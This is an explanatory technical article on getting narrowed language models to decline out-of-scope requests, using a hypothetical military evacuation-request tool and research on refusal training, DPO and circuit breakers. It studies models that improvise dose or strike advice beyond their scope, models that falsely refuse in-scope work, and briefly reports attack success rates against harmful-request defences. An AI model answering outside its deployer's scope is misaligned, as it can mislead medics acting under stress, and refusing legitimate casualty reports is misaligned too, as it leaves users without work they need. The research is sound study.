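# Teaching narrowed language models to decline out-of-scope requests

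## Why a model tuned for one task still answers everything else

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far and then picking one. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any document. Most then train it further on requests paired with good replies, a step called instruction tuning, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions like it. The resulting model is general-purpose and can translate, write code, explain chemistry and compose verse.

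A deployer often wants a general-purpose language model to do only one bounded task, such as answering questions about a piece of software or filling in a form. A *narrowed model* is one that someone has tuned or instructed to do such a task. Its *scope* is the set of requests the deployer means it to handle. Any other request is an *out-of-scope request*, regardless of whether it is harmful or the model could answer it well. Narrowed models tend to answer such requests anyway. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) notes that shopping bots have given coding advice. Getting narrowed models to decline takes separate work, because the usual ways of narrowing a model do little to produce refusals.

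### How developers narrow a model

The easiest way to narrow a model to one task is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 assistants this way for *OffTopicEval*, a benchmark of whether single-purpose assistants stay on their subject. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, a stock reply for anything outside its role, and sample refusals. The prompt is only additional text before the answer. It shifts the answer's probabilities but leaves the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, unchanged.

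Fine-tuning does change the weights. The developer collects $n$ examples, each a request $x_i$ with a wanted response $y_i$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The quantity shrinks as the model gives the wanted responses higher probability, so training makes good task answers more likely.

Adjusting every weight is expensive, and many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. They freeze each large weight matrix $W$ and learn a small correction to it:

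$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With rank $r=16$, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so there are about 131,000 numbers to train, under 1% of the original. The factor $\alpha$ scales the size of the correction. In *TC3-VLM*, Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026) used this method with $r=16$ and $\alpha=64$ to adapt a general model to questions about videos of battlefield casualty care. They computed the training loss on the answers only, as is common. A LoRA adapter leaves the original matrices unchanged, so a developer who removes $BA$ gets the general model back.

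### A hypothetical evacuation-request model

Suppose an army tunes a model to turn a medic's spoken casualty report into a nine-line medical evacuation request, the standard message for requesting an evacuation vehicle or aircraft. This model is hypothetical, but researchers are moving towards such tools. *Demonstrating Tactical Combat Casualty Care in Simulated Environments* (Little, Rivera-Nichols and colleagues, 2025) describes a US military project that records simulated treatment with microphones and sensors so that software can learn to fill in the casualty card. Slides from MHSRS, the US military's health research symposium, show a system that processes a first responder's spoken description with speech recognition and a language model.

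The lines of the request, following the Army Study Guide's *9 Line MEDEVAC Request* for the first eight and the U.S. Air Force's *9 Line Medical Evacuation Request* for the last, are:

1. location of the pickup site
2. radio frequency and call sign
3. number of patients by urgency
4. special equipment, such as a hoist or ventilator
5. number of patients on litters and number able to walk
6. enemy troops at the pickup site (in peacetime, the wounds and injuries)
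7. how the unit will mark the site
8. patients' nationality and status
9. nuclear, biological or chemical hazards (in peacetime, the terrain)

The model then receives four requests. The first is an ordinary report: "Two casualties. One needs surgery urgently and is on a litter, the other is priority and can walk. Possible enemy in the area. We'll mark with smoke." The model should put one patient under code B and one under code C on line 3, P for possible enemy troops on line 6, and C for smoke on line 7. The other requests are "what dose of this drug should I give?", "which position should we strike to clear the landing zone?" and "write a poem". All three are out of scope because the army built the tool only to write evacuation requests.

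### Why the training examples never teach it to decline

Suppose the army's training set holds 5,000 spoken reports, each paired with a correct nine-line request. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct request given a report. The probabilities of all possible replies to a report must sum to one, so every other reply to that report, including a refusal, becomes less likely. The training objective contains no term for "write a poem". The model's reply to that prompt may still shift, because the same weights serve every prompt, but nothing steers the shift towards declining, and all 5,000 examples show a prompt being answered in full.

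If the army started from an instruction-tuned model, the model could already write the poem, and the new examples don't train it to stop. Most real projects probably start this way. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a military model that kept nearly all of its general benchmark performance after tuning on 1.6 million records.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that bears on whether a pretrained model with no instruction tuning stays narrow when it is taught one task. The researchers took two such models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, each with about 7 billion weights, and tuned copies of them on one kind of data per copy: short Python programs, school maths problems, poems, recipes or chess games. If the models stayed narrow, one tuned on poetry and asked for a recipe would probably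 write a poem or produce rubbish. The researchers gave the tuned models a broad set of everyday instructions and had a judge model compare the replies with those of the same pretrained model after ordinary instruction tuning. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
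| Maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Narrow tuning made the models much better at general requests, except when the task was chess. When asked how US states got their names, the model tuned only on Python programs gave a list of states with explanations. Some of the explanations were wrong, and the answers were clearly worse than those of a properly instruction-tuned model. The army's shortcut of tuning a raw model on one task may therefore cause the general answering that the army hoped to leave out.

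Hewitt and colleagues think a model tuned for one task still answers other requests because it learned most of what it needs to follow instructions during pretraining. Given an instruction, the untuned Llama model assigned a higher probability to the matching response than to a good response to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version did. It gave other continuations even higher probabilities, but apparently only small changes are needed to make it answer. The researchers wrote three rules by hand that make the response likelier to end as it grows longer, penalise repeated words, and shift the probabilities of 15 particular words. They lowered the probabilities of some of those words, such as "I" and "We", because the pretrained model used them to begin mistaken refusals. With these rules and no further training, the untuned Llama model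 had a win rate of 24.4%. Consistent with this explanation, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, found that several pretrained models learned to follow instructions from training text that contained none.

How the evacuation model handles an out-of-scope request may depend on how closely the request resembles its training data. The maths-tuned model wrote in the style of its training set when a request closely resembled a maths problem. It answered most other requests normally, but often added the four hash marks and a number that ended every training example. Similarly, the evacuation model might write a decent poem with a grid reference at the bottom. Its response to the strike question is harder to predict because the question shares its vocabulary with line 6. The model might answer the question or force it into the nine-line form.

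The second is chess, where the tuned models produced a chess game in response to almost any request. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because chess games open in so few ways. A nine-line request is also rigid, so the evacuation model might behave more like the chess models than the poetry ones, though Python is fairly rigid too and did not have this effect. That would be no improvement, because a model that responds to "write a poem" with an evacuation request for nonexistent patients has still not declined, and someone might send an aircraft in response.

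This evidence is limited because the win rates measure the quality of replies, not how often a model answered or refused, and the models were small and old by 2026 standards. Newer models are probably even more likely to answer out-of-scope requests, since developers increasingly mix instruction examples into pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues seem right that anyone who deploys a model tuned for one task should test it as if releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

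### Why some improvised answers are worse than others

A model *improvises* when it answers an out-of-scope or unanswerable request from general skill instead of declining. If a medic asks for a poem, improvising one uses a few seconds and some battery. The medic can see at a glance that it is a poem, and nobody will act on it.

Someone under stress may be shown a wrong dose that looks the same as a right one, on a device the army issued for medical work. The army's testers checked forms but did not check doses. General medical knowledge can also be wrong for the setting. Kim and colleagues sampled 149 answers about battlefield care from models without their specialised tuning and found errors of doctrine in 41. Four of those substituted civilian or hospital practice. One of the four gave transport to a hospital as the next step after a needle decompression of the chest, when the medic should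 first reassess the patient's breathing and circulation.

The medic has no basis for trusting the evacuation model's advice on drug doses, because nobody has tested the model on them and its tuning may have changed how well it handles them. Improvised medical advice can still be good. *Conversational AI in tactical combat casualty care* reports that help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not tuned for the task, improved the accuracy of medics' ventilator settings by 79.7% in a combat simulation. But the researchers had tested GPT-4o on ventilator settings, so there was evidence for trusting its help with them.

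The strike question is dangerous in the same way, but it puts more people at risk. A sound answer depends on where friendly troops and civilians are and who has authority to order the strike, and a casualty report includes little or none of this information. The model can still produce a fluent reply because its training data describes many landing sites with enemy troops nearby.

### Four outcomes and two rates

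A request is either in scope or out of it, and the model either answers or declines. That gives four outcomes:

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Accepted request | False refusal |
| Out of scope | Leak | Scope refusal |

A *leak* is an out-of-scope request that gets a substantive answer or action. A *false refusal* is the opposite mistake, and for this tool it means a medic with a casualty and no evacuation request. Two rates summarise the table:

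$$\text{in-scope acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{in-scope requests answered}}{\text{all in-scope requests}}$$

$$\text{out-of-scope refusal rate} = \frac{\text{out-of-scope requests declined}}{\text{all out-of-scope requests}}$$

Lei and colleagues use the same two measures. Acceptance does not mean correctness, since a casualty report that comes back with the wrong grid reference still counts as accepted. A deployer therefore has to measure the quality of the forms separately.

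Suppose testers send four versions of the evacuation model 1,000 requests, of which 900 are casualty reports and 100 are out of scope. All the numbers here are invented.

| System | Reports answered (of 900) | Out-of-scope declined (of 100) | Acceptance rate | Refusal rate | All requests handled as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 900 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
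| Tuned on reports only | 897 | 12 | 99.7% | 12% | 90.9% |
| Also trained to decline | 864 | 85 | 96% | 85% | 94.9% |

Each of the first two systems scores perfectly on one rate without distinguishing between requests, so neither rate means much alone. The last column can also mislead. A system that answers everything gets 90% there because 90% of the traffic is in scope, and it would get 99% if 99% were. Lei and colleagues combine the two rates in a harmonic mean, $2AR/(A+R)$, where $A$ is the acceptance rate and $R$ the refusal rate. The mean is zero for the first two systems, about 21% for the model tuned only on reports and about 90% for the model that also learned to decline. It treats the two rates as equally important, which this army might not. The fourth system stops 73 more leaks than the third but also declines 33 more casualty reports. Whether that is an improvement depends on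 how many of the leaks were harmless, such as poems.

A commander also needs to know in advance what the system will do. If the model reliably declines questions about doses and targets, the unit can plan for that by having medics call a doctor about doses and sending targeting questions to the staff who handle fires. If it declines 85% of the time and the rest depends on wording, nobody can write a procedure around it, and a medic who has had three sensible answers about doses will probably trust the fourth. Lei and colleagues take the stricter view that even a harmless leak matters, arguing that a model which fails to refuse obviously off-topic requests lacks the "control integrity" that more complex rules demand. They state this as a belief, and a model could plausibly write poems on request while still refusing targeting questions, particularly if its developers had trained it on targeting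 questions. But to know that, the commander would need test results for targeting questions specifically, not an average refusal rate. Two models can both answer 15 out-of-scope requests in 100, but a commander can plan far more easily around one that answers only requests for poems than around one that might answer anything.

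## What counts as out of scope

Testers can report that a model declined 85 of 100 out-of-scope requests only if someone has already decided which requests are out of scope. A request for a poem is easy to classify, but many of the requests that matter to an army are harder, partly because people confuse scope with other reasons for declining.

### A line that the deployer draws

Let $X$ be the set of all requests a system could receive. The deployer picks a subset $S$, the scope, and everything else in $X$ is out of scope:

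$$s(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every request is either in scope or out of scope. Scope doesn't depend on the model's abilities or on the consequences of answering. If the army decides that its evacuation tool may also fill in casualty cards, requests for them come into scope even though the model hasn't changed.

A request $x$ has to include the conversation so far, not just the latest message. For example, "Make that two" is in scope just after an evacuation request but meaningless on its own. The request may also include facts that never appear in the text, such as who is speaking and whether the unit is on exercise.

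Deployers cannot list all of $S$, so they write a description of it, and developers build a system that roughly follows the description. The description may differ from what the deployer wanted, and the system may not always follow it. A test that takes its labels from the description will detect only the system's mistakes, not errors in the description itself.

### Four other reasons to withhold an answer

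An answer might do harm. The model might not know it. Nobody might be able to answer the question as posed, or this particular user might have no right to ask. Each of these can come apart from scope, as six requests to the evacuation model show:

| Request | In scope? | Harmless? | Model knows enough? | Answerable as posed? | User authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medic asks for a poem | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
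| "He's only priority, but put urgent so the aircraft comes sooner" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A report gives the pickup site as "Falcon", the unit's new name for a hill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "One casualty in total, two on litters" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A passer-by picks up the medic's handset and reports a real casualty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A medic asks which position to strike | No | No | No | No | No |

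The request falsely marked "urgent" is the kind of form the army built the tool to write, but it could divert an aircraft from another patient. The tool should ask for a grid reference to replace "Falcon" and a corrected number to replace the impossible litter count. Refusing either request as out of scope would be a mistake, because the medic would conclude that the tool doesn't handle evacuation requests.

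The passer-by may use the same words as a medic, so a system that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. The army could write "for medics of this battalion" into the scope, which would make the passer-by's report out of scope, but it would still need a login to enforce that.

The strike question fails every criterion, which makes it a poor test of scope. A refusal may come from general safety training the model had before the army tuned it. Testers would learn more from a question that is harmless, easy and close to the task, such as how many litters fit in a particular helicopter. The model may well be confident of the answer, so a rule of answering only when confident would allow it to answer.

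### Scope among the reasons for abstention

*Abstention* means withholding an answer, for any reason. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, surveyed research on it and sorted the reasons under three headings: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. For a request $x$ and a draft reply $y$, they score how answerable the request is, $a(x)$, how confident the model is in its reply, $c(x,y)$, and how well the request and reply fit human values, $h$. Each score runs from 0 to 1. The system then declines according to

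$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any of } a,\,c,\,h \text{ is } 0\\ 0 & \text{if all of them are } 1\\ M(a,c,h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where 1 is a full refusal, 0 is a full answer, and $M$ is whatever rule the designer chooses for combining the scores, such as a weighted average or a threshold.

The poem scores about 1 on all three, so this system writes it. The formula has no term for scope, understandably, since Wen and colleagues were writing about general-purpose chatbots. It covers the other reasons to decline fairly well. The impossible litter count lowers $a$, "Falcon" should lower $c$, and the false "urgent" lowers $h$. No term obviously covers the passer-by, though $h$ could cover some cases through safety or privacy.

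Wen and colleagues let the designer define the three functions, so a designer could set $a(x)=0$ for poems. But the system would then treat a poem and a contradictory casualty report as the same fault, and would probably give both the same reply. It seems better to add $s(x)$ as a fourth function and decline whenever it is 0. Test sets need the same separation, so a request meant to test only scope has to pass the other checks and fail only on $s(x)$. Wen and colleagues found that most existing test sets cover a single heading, and they cite Brahman and colleagues' *The Art of Saying No* (2024) as arguing for broader evaluation.

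The survey also helps clarify what counts as declining. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies that refuse and then answer anyway. If the evacuation model refuses to advise on doses and then suggests one, the medic still has a dose, so testers should count the reply as a leak. Wen and colleagues do not count ignoring or reframing a question as abstention at all. By that standard, a model that forces the strike question into a nine-line request has not declined it.

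Their measures need more care. One version of *abstention recall* is

$$\frac{\text{correct refusals}}{\text{correct refusals}+\text{missed refusals}+\text{wrong answers to answerable requests}}$$

Suppose the invented system that declined 85 of 100 out-of-scope requests also made errors in 50 of the 864 forms it produced from casualty reports. Its out-of-scope refusal rate is 85%, but its abstention recall, which also counts those 50 errors as cases it should have declined, is $85/(85+15+50)$, or about 57%. Counting errors this way makes sense if the model should decline whenever it would otherwise be wrong, but not as a measure of scope, because a casualty report is in scope even if the model makes a mistake in the evacuation request.

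### Near requests, and a second meaning of "out-of-scope"

An out-of-scope request is *near* if it shares the task's subject and vocabulary, and *far* if it plainly does not. The poem is far, while the dose, strike and helicopter questions are near. Distance is a matter of degree and has little to do with danger. A request for bomb-making instructions is further from the task than the helicopter question, but much more dangerous to answer.

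In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of near questions about civilian news. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds a relevant document and a language model answers from it. They call a question out-of-scope when it resembles the document but cannot be answered from it. For example, one article covers football injuries before the third week of a season, including Justin Jefferson's. The matching out-of-scope question asks why the Vikings picked Jefferson in the 2020 draft, which the article doesn't discuss.

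To write such questions, the researchers took 2,000 articles from 2024 and had a model list each article's main claims. They hid a third of the claims at a time and had the model guess the missing ones without seeing the article. After several rounds, they threw out any guess that the article supported and turned the rest into about 10,200 questions. Five search systems looked for each question's source among the 2,000 articles. They ranked the right article first 46% to 56% of the time and in the top ten 75% to 85% of the time. An army could similarly grade its own test questions by how closely they match real casualty reports.

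The researchers then measured how often models pointed out that the document had no answer. Three of the six models they tested did as follows:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the document | 13.9% | 62.1% | 71.0% |
| The same, with two worked examples | 62.4% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Reason step by step, and state if there is no answer | 61.1% | 79.5% | 92.0% |

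Peng and colleagues attribute the larger models' gains in the last row to better use of step-by-step reasoning. That may be right, but the prompt in that row was the only one that explicitly told the model to say when a question had no answer, and that instruction alone could explain much of the gain. The models are also old by 2026 standards.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to detect out-of-scope questions. On Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected them more accurately than asking the model directly. The probe on Llama 3.2 3B did about as well as prompting the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. On GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, a probe did no better than guessing. These results suggest that a capable enough model's activations can indicate that a document lacks an answer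 even when the model's reply is wrong about this.

It is unclear how far this carries over to the evacuation tool, because Peng and colleagues define scope by what a document can answer, while the deployer decides what the tool is for. Suppose the army builds a different tool, for answering questions from an evacuation manual, and a medic asks how many litters fit in a helicopter. The manual doesn't say, so Peng and colleagues would call the question out of scope. The army would call it in scope, since the tool exists for such questions, and would want the model to reply that the manual has no answer. A model could be excellent at noticing gaps in the manual and still fail to decline unrelated requests, such as a request for a poem.

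### Five ways to write a scope down

A deployer can describe a scope by topics, tasks, permitted output, conditions of use or examples. Four hard cases separate them:

- **Mixed request:** a medic gives a full casualty report and adds, "how much ketamine can he have while we wait?"
- **Follow-up:** the tool has written the request, and the medic asks, "why did you put him down as urgent?"
- **Emergency:** a patient stops breathing, the medic cannot reach a doctor, and asks the tool what to do.
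- **Changed mission:** a peacetime exercise comes under real fire, and a casualty report follows.

The table gives what a perfectly obedient system would do under each description alone.

| Scope written as | Mixed request | Follow-up | Emergency | Changed mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics: "casualties and evacuation" | Answers both parts | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Tasks: "turn a casualty report into a nine-line request" | Writes the form, declines the dose | Unclear | Declines | Answers, but which version of the form? |
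| Output: "a peacetime nine-line request or a fixed refusal" | Writes the form, drops the dose question | Declines | Declines | Writes the wrong version |
| Conditions: "this battalion's medics, during this exercise" | Answers both parts | Answers | Answers | Declines |
| Examples: 400 requests that officers have labelled | Depends on the closest example | Depends on the closest example | Depends on the closest example | Probably has no close example |

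Defining scope by topic is too loose for this tool, because a dose question is about a casualty and would count as in scope. Defining it by task works better. Ordinary software can check a rule about output by rejecting any reply that isn't a valid form or the fixed refusal, but it can't check whether the patients on the form exist. Conditions limit who may use the tool and when, so they only help alongside something that limits what it does. Most deployers should probably combine a task list with an output rule and use examples to show which requests are out of scope.

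The army can set a rule in advance for splitting the mixed request. The tool then writes the evacuation request and notes in its output that it hasn't answered the dose question. Without that note, the medic may wait for an answer.

The follow-up is harder to classify. Repeating what the medic reported ("you said he needs surgery") seems harmless, but defending the choice of "urgent" requires medical judgement. Wen and colleagues note that existing methods for screening queries mostly overlook how earlier turns affect later judgements. Here, the question's meaning depends on those earlier turns.

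If the system declines medical questions, a workable exception for emergencies needs a trigger that the system can check, such as a lost link to the doctor, and a limit on what it releases, such as a first-aid card that army doctors have approved. Risk to life is too broad a trigger. A life is at risk in most situations where anyone uses this tool, so the exception would let through nearly every dose question.

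Even the request form changes with the mission, because line 6 covers enemy troops only in wartime. A tool that keeps using the peacetime form will request an aircraft without reporting enemy fire at the landing site.

### Can the wording settle such cases in advance?

Adding the sentence "Decline anything not listed here" to a list of permitted requests is worthwhile because it puts every request either in or out of scope. But readers may still disagree about whether a request is on the list, such as whether a wounded patrol dog counts as a casualty. The rule can also give a clear answer that the deployer would reject on seeing the case, such as declining to help a real casualty because the list covers only exercises.

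Even careful readers disagree somewhat about what is out of scope. In a study by Peng and colleagues, pairs of trained graduate students used written guidelines to judge whether questions were out of scope for short news extracts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was between 0.75 and 0.86. That is good, but the students had a simple criterion, a few hundred words to check and no injured person in front of them. Officers judging requests against an army's scope would probably agree less.

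Even the researchers were inconsistent about what counts as out of scope. They define an out-of-scope question as one the document lacks the information to answer, but their instruction to models for detecting one asks whether the question mentions people, places, organisations or other things absent from the document. If the document names a player but doesn't give his salary, a question about his salary fits the definition, but the instruction could miss it because the question mentions nobody new.

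One could instead tell the model what the tool is for, such as getting casualties evacuated quickly, and let it judge the hard cases. A capable model might judge many of them well, but the commander would no longer know beforehand which requests it would decline, and that predictability was much of the reason for narrowing the model.

A written scope can probably settle nearly all far requests and most near ones. For the rest, the deployer can at least specify who decides. A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, takes this approach for AI in weapon systems. It would require limits on a system's actions, targets, area, time and context, which the system could not widen "without explicit human authorization". For the evacuation tool, that could mean naming an officer who can switch it to the wartime form within minutes. Testers should also have two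 officers label the test requests independently, and should report results on the disputed requests separately, because neither answering nor refusing those is clearly an error.

### The Pentagon's "well-defined uses"

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which requires something close to a written scope. Under this principle, "Reliable", the department promised that its AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses" and that it would test their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout their life cycles. The department repeated this wording in a May 2021 memo on putting the principles into practice.

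The principle is probably still in force. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, on an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, describes the principles as adopted policy. But the policy around them has shifted towards speed. Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describes three January 2026 memos calling for rapid experimentation with commercial models and the removal of "bureaucratic barriers". Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) reports that in June the president replaced an earlier national security memorandum on AI and called for the department to update its policy, which could yet affect the 2020 text. The U.S. Senate bill would tie AI in weapon systems to the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, but it would not cover a tool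 that only fills in evacuation forms.

Compliance with the principles is uneven. The GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects about six tenets derived from them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

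Even full compliance with the principle would leave open how narrow a use must be and who defines it. "Turning casualty reports into nine-line requests" is an explicit, well-defined use. "Supporting medics in the field" might pass as one too, and it would put every dose question in scope. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the 2019 proposal from the department's outside advisers, had "domain of use" where the adopted text has "uses". "Domain" perhaps suggests a boundary more strongly, but it doesn't define that boundary any more precisely. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, judges the five principles insufficient for putting responsible AI into practice and calls for clear, well-defined terms.

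The bigger gap is that the principle requires tests within the defined uses, while leaks happen outside them. An army could run 10,000 casualty reports through the evacuation model, never ask it for a dose or a target, and still meet the wording in full. The next principle, "Governable", partly fills the gap by requiring that the department can disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". But an improvised dose would count as unintended behaviour only if the army's written scope had made clear that the tool was not for doses.

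## Training a model to decline

The evacuation model answers dose questions partly because none of its 5,000 training examples contains a refusal. *Abstention training* adds examples of refusals, which change the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. An army can only collect examples of a few kinds of out-of-scope request, but the model also has to decline kinds that nobody thought of. Training methods differ a lot in how well they teach a model to do this, at least on civilian tasks such as judging film reviews and handling banking chats.

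### Supervised refusal training

The simplest method is to fine-tune on out-of-scope requests as well, with a refusal as the wanted response. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be a set of in-scope requests $x$ with correct answers $y$, $D_{\text{out}}$ a set of out-of-scope requests, and $y_{\text{no}}$ a fixed refusal. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L=-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{in}}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{|D_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{out}}}\log p_\theta(y_{\text{no}}\mid x)$$

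where $|D|$ is the number of examples in a set and $\lambda$ sets how much refusals count relative to correct answers. Yunis and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and used "I cannot answer that." as the refusal every time.

The army would keep its casualty reports and add pairs such as "write a poem" with "I can only write evacuation requests."

More than one rule fits such data. Suppose the army's out-of-scope examples are all poems and sums. A model that declines only poems and sums would have a very low loss, and so would a model that declines everything except casualty reports. Only the second model would decline the question about which position to strike, and the objective doesn't favour it over the first. The army can find out which rule its model follows only by testing it on kinds of request that were absent from training.

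### Preference training

Supervised training shows the model a refusal but never marks the poem as a bad reply. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does, because it trains on pairs of replies to the same request. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to score replies. Each of the $n$ examples has a request $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a dispreferred reply $y^-$, and training minimises

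$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

$p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, so each fraction measures how much more likely a reply has become. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy.

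For the request "write a poem", the army would mark the refusal as preferred and a poem as dispreferred. Before training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss for this pair is about 0.69. Suppose training makes the refusal four times as likely and the poem half as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls only to 0.59, so changing the model further can still reduce it a lot. With $\beta=0.75$, the loss falls to 0.19 and further changes can reduce it only a little. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to where it started. Yunis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.75.

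For a casualty report, the preferred response is the correct form and the dispreferred response is a refusal. These pairs teach the model little about filling in forms, because it can satisfy them by making refusals less likely without getting any better at grid references. The army could add pairs that contrast a correct form with a slightly wrong one.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) took a different approach, representation rerouting, designed to stop harmful output. As a model reads text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's *representation*. Representation rerouting trains the model until its representations of unwanted material no longer resemble those it had before training, so it can't use them to write a sensible answer.

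Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's representations of $x$ at certain layers, and $h_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. For scope, the method needs two losses:

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\bigl(0,\cos(h_0(x),h_\theta(x))\bigr)\ \text{ for } x\in D_{\text{out}}$$

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h_0(x)-h_\theta(x)\rVert\ \text{ for } x\in D_{\text{in}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the maximum stops training from pushing them any further apart than that. The double bars measure distance, so $L_{\text{retain}}$ keeps in-scope representations where they were. (Yunis and colleagues square this distance.) At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

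$$L=c\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{reroute}}+c\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

with $c$ a constant. Training starts by only disrupting representations and ends by giving both losses equal weight.

This objective doesn't train the model to write a refusal, and the output doesn't look like one. When Yunis and colleagues asked a model trained this way for a letter to its younger self, it produced "words words TV, words TV" and then kept repeating "TV". They counted such output as a refusal, but a medic might well think the device had broken. Repetition is easy to detect, so ordinary software could replace the nonsense with a standard message. In a sample of 90 outputs, their detector missed one refusal and raised no false alarms. Zou and colleagues suggest steering the representations towards a proper refusal instead, but they left that for later work.

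On harmful requests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B from 76.7% to 9.8%, but there was some reason to doubt that they would work on out-of-scope requests. Zou and colleagues argue that the method generalises because developers only need to cover "a well defined set" of harmful outputs, not every way of asking for them. Out-of-scope outputs are not a well-defined set, since they include everything except responses to evacuation requests.

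The methods use the army's examples as follows:

| Method | Casualty report | "Write a poem" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Copy the correct form | Copy the refusal |
| DPO | Prefer the correct form to a refusal | Prefer the refusal to a poem |
| Circuit breakers | Keep the representations as they were | Turn the representations away from the originals |

### Which methods extend to unseen kinds of request?

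Yunis and colleagues compared all of these methods. They sorted public datasets into ten kinds of request: sentiment analysis, toxic-language detection, summarisation, text completion, story writing, dialogue writing, working out the result of a described function ("program execution"), question answering, school maths, and everyday requests such as recipes. For each run, they chose which kinds the model should accept and which it should reject, and usually trained it on 2,048 examples of each, using LoRA. They tested the model on 256 new requests of every kind, including kinds it had not been trained to accept or reject.

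The first experiments used sentiment analysis as the scope and four other kinds of task as reject examples, on three models (Mistral-7B, Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). A system prompt telling the model to refuse everything else was not enough. Training helped, but how much each method helped varied by model.

Two further runs on Mistral-7B are more informative. In one, the scope covered six kinds of classification and generation, and the reject examples were school maths and program execution. The other run swapped the two sets. In both runs, question answering and everyday requests were the kinds not seen in training. Every trained model also had the system prompt.

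| Scope | Method | Task score | False refusals | Refusals, trained kinds | Refusals, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and generation | System prompt only | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| | Supervised | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| | DPO | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| | Supervised, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Maths and programming | System prompt only | 0.15 | 16% | 33% | 28% |
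| | Supervised | 0.26 | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| | DPO | 0.23 | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.14 | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| | Supervised, then circuit breakers | 0.27 | 26% | 100% | 64% |

The task score is a rough measure of answer quality from 0 to 1. The researchers also tested a probe, which screens requests before the model answers and doesn't change how the model behaves.

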